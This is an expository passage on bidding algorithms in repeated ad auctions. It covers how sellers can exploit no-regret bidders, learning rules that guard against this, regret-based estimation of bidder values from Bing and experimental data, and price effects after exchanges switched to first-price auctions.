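The seller's total is 7/24, or about 0.29, compared with 0.25 from a fixed price. An agent with a value of 1 earns 1/2 per auction by bidding 1/2. A bid of 1/4 would earn 3/4 per auction after the reserve falls, but its total earnings catch up with those from bidding 1/2 only at the end. An agent with a value of 1/2 would earn nothing by paying 1/2, so the seller charges slightly less to make sure the agent bids.

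Braverman and colleagues prove that a falling reserve is the best the seller can do in this case. Let $q_i$ be the probability of value $v_i$, $x_i$ the share of auctions that the buyer wins when it has that value, and $u_i$ its average payoff. The highest possible revenue solves the linear program

$$\max \sum_i q_i\,(v_i x_i - u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)\,x_j \;\text{ whenever } v_j < v_i,$$

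with $u_i \ge 0$ and $0 \le x_i \le 1$. The constraint means that the buyer must earn at least as much as it would by always bidding some lower value $v_j$. In a truthful auction, the right-hand side would also include $u_j$, because the buyer could claim to have value $v_j$ and receive everything that a buyer with that value receives. In the example, the agent earns 1/2 on average when its value is 1. If it had copied its own behaviour at a value of 1/2, it would have switched to the lower bid after a third of the run and earned 2/3.

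The gain from falling reserves can be large. Suppose values range from 1 to $H$ and exceed any price $p$ in that range with probability $1/p$. Every fixed price then earns 1, but falling reserves can earn revenue that grows like $\ln \ln H$, while the average value grows like $\ln H$. Ignoring constants, when $H$ is a million, $\ln \ln H$ is 2.6 and $\ln H$ is 13.8. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues found formal barriers to extending the linear program to several buyers.

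Braverman and colleagues ask whether a buyer could ever benefit from being exploitable. The buyer in the example can, because the falling reserve lets it win more often than a fixed price of 1/2 would. It earns an average of 1/6 per auction instead of 1/8. But it would earn 1/4 with a fixed price of 1/4, which is as profitable for the seller as a fixed price of 1/2.

### Regret across values

In the auction with free items, the agent earns nothing overall when its value is 1/2, because it keeps paying 1 until the end. If it had acted as it does when its value is 1/4, it would have stopped after two-thirds of the run and earned an average of 1/6 per auction. Braverman and colleagues base a defence on this comparison. The agent runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each value, and each copy can either choose a bid or act as the copy for some lower value would. If a copy has low regret,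 acting as the copy for any one lower value throughout would not have earned it much more.

This adapts swap regret from bids to values. Ordinary swap regret would not detect the problem, because the agent always bids 1 when its value is 1/2, and replacing that bid with 0 would gain nothing.

In games without private values, low ordinary swap regret is enough to prevent an opponent from gaining by changing its behaviour over time. If a learner has no swap regret, each action it chose was a best response to the opponent's average behaviour in the rounds where it chose that action. The opponent could therefore have done about as well by committing to some fixed behaviour from the start.

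With private values, the protection comes from the link between regret and truthful auctions. Suppose the seller took the average chance of winning and the average price that each value received over the whole run, and offered these pairs to a buyer as a menu in a single sale. A buyer with no regret across values would choose the pair meant for its own value, or another at least as expensive. The menu is therefore a valid one-off auction, and Myerson proved that no such auction earns more than his optimal one. The seller can therefore do no better than post the best fixed price, apart from an error that grows more slowly than the number of auctions. The defence also works for several bidders if they all use a version that compares every pair of values, in which case the cap is the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction for those bidders.

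This protection increases the agent's regret and computation. When values can be any number between 0 and 1, Kumar and colleagues calculate that regret over $T$ auctions is of order $T^{7/8}$ and that the computation for each auction grows like $T^{1/8}$. For a million auctions, $T^{7/8}$ is about 178,000, compared with 1,000 for the usual $\sqrt{T}$.

### Quantile strategies and gradient ascent

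Kumar and colleagues avoid this cost by giving the agent one strategy for all values instead of a separate algorithm for each. The strategy never bids less for a higher value, so a few thresholds describe it completely. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent bids as follows:

| Value | Bid | Probability of this bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
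| 0.8 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

The probabilities in the last column are the quantile strategy. The agent's value determines its bid, so these probabilities do not mean that it randomizes. The agent uses the distribution of its values to convert the probabilities into thresholds. If low values were more common, the same probabilities would correspond to lower thresholds.

When the strategy is described by probabilities, the expected payoff is concave, so moving probability towards a bid brings smaller and smaller gains. Standard methods for maximizing concave functions then apply. Kumar and colleagues use online gradient ascent on the probabilities of bidding at least each amount. In the example, the probability of bidding at least 0.25 is 0.7, and the probability of bidding at least 0.50 is 0.2.

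Suppose the lowest winning bid is 0.25, set by a reserve or a competitor. The lowest value at which the agent would have won is then 0.3. Raising the first probability lets the agent win at values just below 0.3, for a profit of about 0.05. Raising the second only makes it pay 0.25 more for items it would have won anyway. With a step size of 0.1, the first probability rises from 0.7 to 0.705 and the second falls from 0.2 to 0.175. If a step leads to an impossible strategy, the agent moves to the nearest possible one.

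With $K$ bids above zero, the seller's expected revenue from this agent over $T$ first-price auctions is at most

$$\text{Myerson's revenue} \times T + \sqrt{2KT},$$

however the seller changes the reserve. For 100 bids and a million auctions, the second term is about 14,000, or 0.014 per auction. The agent's regret is at most twice that. The bound also holds if rivals are learning, as long as the competing bids do not depend on the agent's current value.

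Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a buyer whose value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(8x)$ for $x$ between 1/8 and almost 1. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/8 per auction. Suppose the seller instead sets a reserve of 1/4 for the first half of the run and 1/8 for the second. A mean-based agent with a value above 1/2 keeps bidding 1/4 to the end, so the seller earns at least 1/64 more per auction than with the best fixed price, a gain of at least 12.5 percent. The gradient ascent agent switches to 1/8 within about $\sqrt{T}$ auctions of the change, so the seller gains almost nothing.

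### Any no-regret rule can be robust

Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, proves that the protection does not depend on gradient ascent. Any no-regret rule provides it if the agent uses the rule as follows:

1. The rule chooses a probability for each bid, and the agent converts these into thresholds.
2. The agent sees its value and makes the corresponding bid.
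3. After the auction, the agent calculates how its expected payoff would change if it gave each bid slightly more probability. These rates of change form the gradient.
4. The agent gives the rule these numbers as if they were the payoffs of the bids.

Cai, Luo and colleagues independently proved the result for one bidder in first-price auctions in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026). The numbers in step 3 are simple in this case. Let $w$ be the lowest value at which the agent's current strategy would have won. A losing bid scores zero, and a winning bid $b$ scores $w - b$. An ordinary learner would score a winning bid as $v - b$, where $v$ is its actual value.

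In the example, $w$ is 0.3, so bids of 0, 0.25 and 0.50 score 0, 0.05 and −0.20. Multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.5 multiplies their probabilities by 1, 1.025 and 0.9. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.18.

Using $w$ keeps a bid from building up a large lead. If the reserve stays at 0.50 for a long time, an ordinary agent with a value of 1 credits a bid of 0.50 with a gain of 0.50 in every auction. An agent that uses $w$ learns to win at lower and lower values, so $w$ approaches 0.50 and the bid's score approaches zero. When the reserve falls, lower bids have only a small lead to overcome.

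The proof for one bidder compares the seller's revenue with the agent's average score. Let $q_b$ be the probability of bid $b$. The average score is

$$\sum_{b \text{ wins}} q_b\,(w - b) = w \times \Pr(\text{win}) - \text{revenue}.$$

The agent wins when its value is above $w$, so $w \times \Pr(\text{win})$ is what the seller would earn by posting a price of $w$. This is at most Myerson's revenue, and any revenue beyond that requires a negative average score. Always bidding zero never gives a negative score, so a no-regret rule's total score can be below zero by at most its regret. The seller's total revenue is therefore at most Myerson's revenue times $T$, plus the regret.

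In the example, the agent pays 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.225 on average. The seller would earn 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 by posting a price of 0.3. The difference of 0.015 equals the agent's average loss, since its average score is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = −0.015.

For several bidders and other auction formats, Zhao replaces the posted price with an auxiliary auction. This auction allocates the item as the real auction would under the bidders' current strategies, but charges the payments that make it optimal for bidders to report their values truthfully. Its revenue is therefore at most that of Myerson's optimal auction. The real auction's additional revenue over the auxiliary auction again equals the bidders' losses in score.

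If all $n$ bidders use multiplicative weights in this way, the seller's expected revenue is at most

$$\text{Myerson's revenue} \times T + O\big(n\sqrt{T \log K}\big).$$

For ten bidders, 100 possible bids and a million auctions, the second term is about 21,000, ignoring constants. Each bidder's regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$, which is the best possible rate.

The seller may change the format in every auction, even after seeing the bidders' current strategies. But a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. The free-then-expensive auctions above satisfy both conditions. The bidders' values must also be independent draws from continuous distributions.

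### Why low regret alone is not enough

The scores give a stricter test than ordinary regret. Because the expected payoff is concave, regret measured by the scores is never lower, and it can be much higher. Cai, Luo and colleagues construct an agent that does better than every fixed strategy and still pays the seller more than Myerson's revenue by a fixed amount per auction.

The proof only requires the agent to do well compared with always bidding zero. Cai, Luo and colleagues use this to tighten the cap on the seller's gain. They combine multiplicative weights with a second algorithm that always bids zero, so that the combined algorithm's total score is never more than a constant below what always bidding zero would score. The seller's total gain over Myerson's revenue then stays below a constant however long the run, while regret rises only slightly, to order $\sqrt{T(\log K + \log T)}$.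 Bidding zero every time would also keep the seller from gaining anything, but the agent would win almost nothing.

Zhao's theorem also changes the explanation of the earlier result. Kumar and colleagues attributed the robustness of gradient ascent to its short memory. Their version corrects an impossible strategy at every step and continues from the corrected one. A "lazy" version keeps an uncorrected running total, which makes it mean-based when it learns separately for each value. But the lazy version is also robust when it learns over quantile strategies, so the decisive change is learning one strategy for all values. Zhao leaves open whether the short-memory version would be robust if it ran separately for each value.

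### What the bidder needs to know

Zhao's method requires the bidder to know the distribution of its own values and to learn what every possible bid would have won and cost. The bidder can work out the latter if the seller publishes all the bids and the auction rule after each round. In a first-price auction, the bidder only needs to be told the lowest bid that would have won, which reflects both the reserve and the competing bids. Google provides this information, but a bidder would have to trust a seller that has a motive to distort it.

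A bidder that does not know the distribution of its values can estimate it, or use a version of gradient ascent from Kumar and colleagues that treats values as uniform. This version still limits the seller's gain to order $\sqrt{T}$ if no small range of values is too likely, but the bound is much weaker. When values really are uniform, with 100 bids and a million auctions, the bound is 200,000 instead of 14,000. This version also limits to order $\sqrt{T}$ what a user could gain by reporting false values to the agent, if the competing bids stay the same.

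Cai, Luo and colleagues instead estimate the distribution from the values the bidder has seen so far. An estimate that is too high would raise the cap on revenue, so they make it low by treating an additional share of values as zero. At 95 percent confidence, this share is about 1.4 percent after 10,000 auctions. The method adds only about $\sqrt{T \log T}$ to the bounds on regret and on the seller's gain, but the proof covers only one bidder in first-price auctions.

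With weaker feedback, a winning bidder does not learn $w$, so it cannot calculate the scores directly. The proofs for quantile strategies do not cover this case, but the slower defence by Braverman and colleagues does, because each copy of their algorithm can learn from its own results alone.

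## Evidence from real bidding data

Low regret is hard to verify in real bidders because regret depends on the bidder's private value. A platform can see that an advertiser bid 0.40 for a click, but not whether the click was worth 0.50 or 5. Economists usually infer the value by assuming that each bid is the best response to the competition. That assumption suits a market in equilibrium, but Hartline reports plenty of evidence that bids in frequent advertising auctions are not in equilibrium. They move in cycles and generally look like the output of algorithms.

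In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that a bidder's regret is low. They treat the bidder's value and regret as two unknowns and work out which pairs fit the observed bids.

### Inferring a value from regret

Suppose a bidder can bid 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and takes part in ten first-price auctions. An analyst sees all the bids:

| Highest competing bid | Auctions in which the bidder bid 0.4 | Auctions in which it bid 0.6 |
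|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The bidder won seven auctions and paid 3.8 in total, so with a value of $v$ it earned $0.7v - 0.38$ per auction. Bidding 0.4 every time would have earned $0.6v - 0.24$, bidding 0.6 every time would have earned $v - 0.6$, and bidding 0.2 would have earned nothing. The analyst can use these payoffs to calculate the regret for each possible value.

| Possible value | Gain from always bidding 0.2 | Gain from always bidding 0.4 | Gain from always bidding 0.6 | Regret |
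|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | −0.39 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The bidder should have bid less to save money if its value is low, or bid more and won every auction if its value is high. No value brings the regret below 0.05, but an analyst who allows regret of up to 0.08 can conclude that the value is between 0.6 and 1.0.

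In general, let $\Delta P(b)$ and $\Delta C(b)$ be the changes in average wins and average payments if the bidder had always bid $b$. A value $v$ and a regret $\epsilon$ fit the data if

$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every bid } b.$$

To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that minimizes regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In the example, this value is 0.9, at which the best fixed bid would have earned 0.30 and the bidder earned 0.05 less, or 17 percent.

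Stronger assumptions narrow the range. Hartline notes that the values consistent with low swap regret are a subset of those consistent with low ordinary regret. In the example, a limit of 0.08 on swap regret puts the value between 0.6 and 0.8.

However, an analyst can infer very little about a bidder's value from some bids. If a bidder in a second-price auction always loses to a bid of 0.80, it has no regret at any value from 0 to 0.80, so the analyst can't tell which of these values it has. The same would apply to the losing agents in the earlier section on second-price auctions.

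The analyst also needs to know what other bids would have won and cost. According to Hartline, an analyst without this information can still estimate it if the bidder explores enough and the analyst knows the probability of each bid. The results are then statistical estimates instead of exact limits.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They picked nine advertiser accounts, all in one industry, that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each account bid separately on each of its many listings (pairs of a keyword and an ad). Bing ran generalized second-price auctions, in which bidding one's value is not always best.

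In a typical account, the average bid was about 60 percent of the inferred value. Nearly 30 percent of listings had almost no regret at the best-fitting value, including some that did better than any fixed bid. The other 70 percent had regrets spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. So about a third of all listings earned at least 20 percent less than they would have with the best fixed bid.

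The method picks the value that gives the bidder the lowest regret, so the true regret may be higher than these figures, even for a listing with an estimated regret of zero. The positive figures are more informative because they mean that no constant value would justify the bids. Nekipelov and colleagues think that the bidders for these listings were still learning. Bids for listings with higher regret also tended to be a little further below the inferred values, which would fit a bidder trying out low bids, but the correlation was weak. Changes in some bidders' values during the week could also explain the positive regret.

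The bids for a listing with no regret could come from multiplicative weights, gradient ascent or a single well-chosen bid that never changes. An analyst needs to know which in order to predict prices or tell whether a seller could exploit the bidder. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) assumes a particular learning algorithm, simulates it and searches for the values that would produce the observed bids, using data from a large shopping website. This method works for any auction format, but accurate estimates depend on choosing the right algorithm.

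### People with known values

The Bing data cannot show whether the inferred values are correct. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method on 120 people, randomly assigning each a value of between 21 and 45 coins per click. Each group of five bid in 1,500 auctions for ad slots, one per second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. Half the groups used generalized second-price rules, and half used Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, under which bidding one's value is always best. Half the participants had to work out their own value from their payoffs.

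The bids never settled. Participants changed them more and more often, even when they knew their values and truthful bidding was best. The allocation still achieved about 90 to 95 percent of the maximum total value.

In the second half of the session, participants with the highest value missed less than 6 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Those with the lowest value missed more than 50 percent, although they had little to earn. They bid for slots that were not worth the price to them, perhaps because they were frustrated by repeated losses. Values were assigned at random, so differences between the participants cannot explain the gap. None of the 60 participants in the generalized second-price auctions did better than the best fixed bid.

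Nisan and Noti then estimated everyone's value from the bids in the second half and compared the estimates with the true values.

| Auction rules | How the analyst estimates the value | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Value with the lowest regret | 23.4% |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Generalized second-price | Value with the lowest regret | 25.5% |
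| Generalized second-price | Assume a best response to average competition | 28.9% |
| Generalized second-price | Assume an equilibrium in each auction | 30.6% |

The regret method did about as well as the other methods while assuming less. Its only statistically significant advantage was over the method in the last row. All the methods were least accurate for participants with the lowest values. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules, the error was about 40 percent for the lowest value and 13 percent for the highest. For low-value participants, averaging their bids was somewhat more accurate than the regret method, though the difference was not significant. Under generalized second-price rules, the regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37 percent on average, because those participants bid as if a click were worth more to them than it was.

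The value with the lowest regret can be a fragile estimate because nearby values often fit almost as well. Nisan and Noti's *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) instead averages all the possible values, weighting each by $e^{-\lambda \times \text{regret}}$, where a higher $\lambda$ puts more weight on the values with the lowest regret. For the four values in the first example and $\lambda = 50$, the estimate is 0.82 instead of 0.9. Hartline reports that this method made better predictions than classical models on several datasets from experiments with people.

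### Predicting the next bid

A platform that wants to change its auction needs to predict how advertisers will respond. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested whether models of learning bidders help with this. They used two weeks of Bing data on several thousand bidders for 13 popular keywords. For each bidder they estimated a value by the averaging method above and then fitted a learning rule. The most successful was a simple form of gradient ascent,

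$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\, u_t'(b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the average bid in hour $t$ and $u_t'$ is the rate at which the payoff would have changed with a slightly higher bid. The bidder raises its bid if bidding more would have paid off in the last hour and lowers it otherwise.

They compared this rule with standard forecasting methods that use only past bids. In one test, they fitted each model to the first 90 percent of a bidder's hours and predicted the rest. In the other, they took days when the bidder bid significantly more during the day than at night, fitted the models to the night-time bids, and predicted the daytime bids.

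| Prediction method | Error for the last 10% of hours | Error for daytime bids |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, from the last two bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model, from the last two bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
| Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Follow the leader | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best response to the last hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

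The errors are average percentages, excluding outliers. They are not comparable between the two columns because the periods differ in length.

The random forest and the linear model did better than gradient ascent when conditions stayed similar, but gradient ascent did best when bids shifted. In both tests, gradient ascent also did much better than the traditional model, which assumes that bidders always respond optimally to the latest competition. When Noti and Syrgkanis predicted only one hour ahead, gradient ascent and the linear model tied under similar conditions, with an error of 8.0 percent. On the daytime bids, gradient ascent had an error of 8.6 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for a neural network, but the difference was not significant.

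The daytime test favoured the learning models by giving them fresh data on clicks and costs throughout the period, while the forecasting methods in the table received only bids. When Noti and Syrgkanis also gave the neural network the economic data, its error was only slightly higher than that of gradient ascent. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the current competition rather than from the theory of regret. The test also covered a daily rise in bids for 260 selected bidders, a much milder change than a new auction format.

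The average prediction error under similar conditions fell further, from 12.0 to 10.8 percent, when the model allowed for bidders who aim for a certain share of the available clicks. If advertisers care about visibility as well as profit from clicks, a method that considers only profit will misjudge their values.

Budgets and return targets cause a similar problem. Suppose a bidder with a value of 1 always bids 0.8 in second-price auctions to stay within its budget. An analyst who ignores the budget would conclude that the bidder is truthful, with a value of 0.8 and no regret. This problem matters more now than when the two Bing studies appeared, because their data predate most of today's automated bidding, which often has to meet budgets or return targets.

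Repeating these studies requires a platform's cooperation. Syrgkanis worked at Microsoft Research when he co-wrote both, and in the later one a Microsoft system calculated what other bids would have won and cost. An advertiser on Google's exchange could estimate its regret from the minimum winning bids in its own auctions, but an outsider does not have those records.

### The switch to first-price auctions

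When an exchange moves from second-price to first-price auctions, bidders who used to bid their full value have to start shading, or bidding below that value. If they are slow to adjust, prices jump. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, measured this on the exchange Xandr, formerly AppNexus, by comparing publishers that had switched with those that had not yet switched. Groups of publishers on Xandr switched at different times, which made the comparison possible.

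The prices below are per thousand ads. Prices and revenue are averages for the 30 days before and after each switch. The last two columns estimate the immediate rise in price caused by the switch. The weighted comparison gives more weight to publishers whose earlier prices moved like those of the publishers that switched.

| Date of switch | Price | Daily revenue | Estimated rise, simple comparison | Estimated rise, weighted comparison |
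|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | \$0.61 to \$0.85 | \$149,000 to \$216,000 | 73% | 43% |
| September 2019 | \$4.71 to \$5.70 | \$14,000 to \$9,700 | 34% | 25% |
| April 2020 | \$3.07 to \$3.72 | \$4,000 to \$3,400 | 41% | 25% |
| June 2020 | \$1.42 to \$2.55 | \$360 to \$520 | 63% | none detectable |

A higher price did not always bring in more money. After the September 2019 switch, the publishers sold 43 percent fewer ads, and their revenue fell by almost a third. Bichler and colleagues also mention exchanges that reported significant losses after switching.

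After the 2017 switch, prices stayed above their old level for about two months, with little sign of falling. After the September 2019 switch, they returned roughly to their old level in about ten weeks, though some estimates show them rising again later. The April 2020 increase lasted up to 15 weeks in the weighted comparison. The estimates for the June 2020 switch are very noisy because it involved a single publisher. Prices did not settle far below their second-price level after any of these switches, unlike in the simulations with Q-learning, but the study followed them for only a few months.

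Goke and colleagues interpret the pattern as bidders gradually learning to shade. Differences between bidders support this interpretation. After the 2017 switch, advertisers that used Xandr's own bidding algorithm paid 39 percent more at first, and the increase was no longer detectable after six days. Other bidders paid 84 percent more, and their increase lasted the full 60 days. Advertisers using Xandr's algorithm also had the smaller increase in two of the three later switches. But Xandr had coordinated the change of format, so its engineers could have prepared the algorithm in advance, and the algorithm's fast response is not necessarily evidence that it learned quickly.

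The Xandr data contain only daily totals, which cannot show whether individual bidders learned. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) uses individual bids from another platform, which switched in early 2019. Prices and revenue at one large publisher rose for about four weeks after the switch and then returned to normal. The paper examines 19 million bids by four large bidders on 11 long-running ads, from one month before the switch to three months after it.

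These bids fell by only about 5 percent on average. To judge whether that was enough, Alcobendas and Zeithammer worked out the lowest value that could justify each bid. If $G(b)$ is the chance that a bid of $b$ wins, a bidder who prefers $b$ to a bid lower by $s$ must have a value of at least

$$b + s \times \frac{G(b-s)}{G(b) - G(b-s)}.$$

Suppose a bid of 1.00 wins half the time and a bid of 0.80 wins 40 percent of the time. The higher bid makes sense only if the item is worth at least 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.80. Nekipelov and colleagues showed that a similar limit on the item's value holds for bidders that merely have no regret.

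If bidders were truthful before the switch, their bids equalled their values. Their bids after the switch made sense only if those values had risen by about 30 percent on average, and this gap did not shrink over the three months. Unless values had risen, the bids on about three-quarters of the ads were still too high at the end, and these bidders had regret because they would have earned more by bidding less.

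The result depends partly on how one measures the old values. If the benchmark is the highest weekly average before the switch, most individual estimates are no longer statistically significant, although the implied values for five ads are still at least 10 percent above it. The sample is also small, and it is unusual because most ads do not run for four months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found no general upward trend in bids after the switch that would suggest rising values. They could not rule out that the bidders were inattentive. A mean-based agent that kept its records from the second-price auctions could also take months to adapt.

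The publisher's prices returned to normal within about five weeks, while these bidders were still bidding too much, so other bidders must have lowered their bids or moved their spending elsewhere. On average, the 11 ads won about twice as many auctions in the first two months as before, which is consistent with weaker competition. A price that returns to its old level, as in the Xandr data, therefore does not show that every bidder has learned to shade its bids.

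Researchers have little chance of repeating these comparisons with current bidding software. *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020) reports that almost all the major display ad auctions had switched by 2020.
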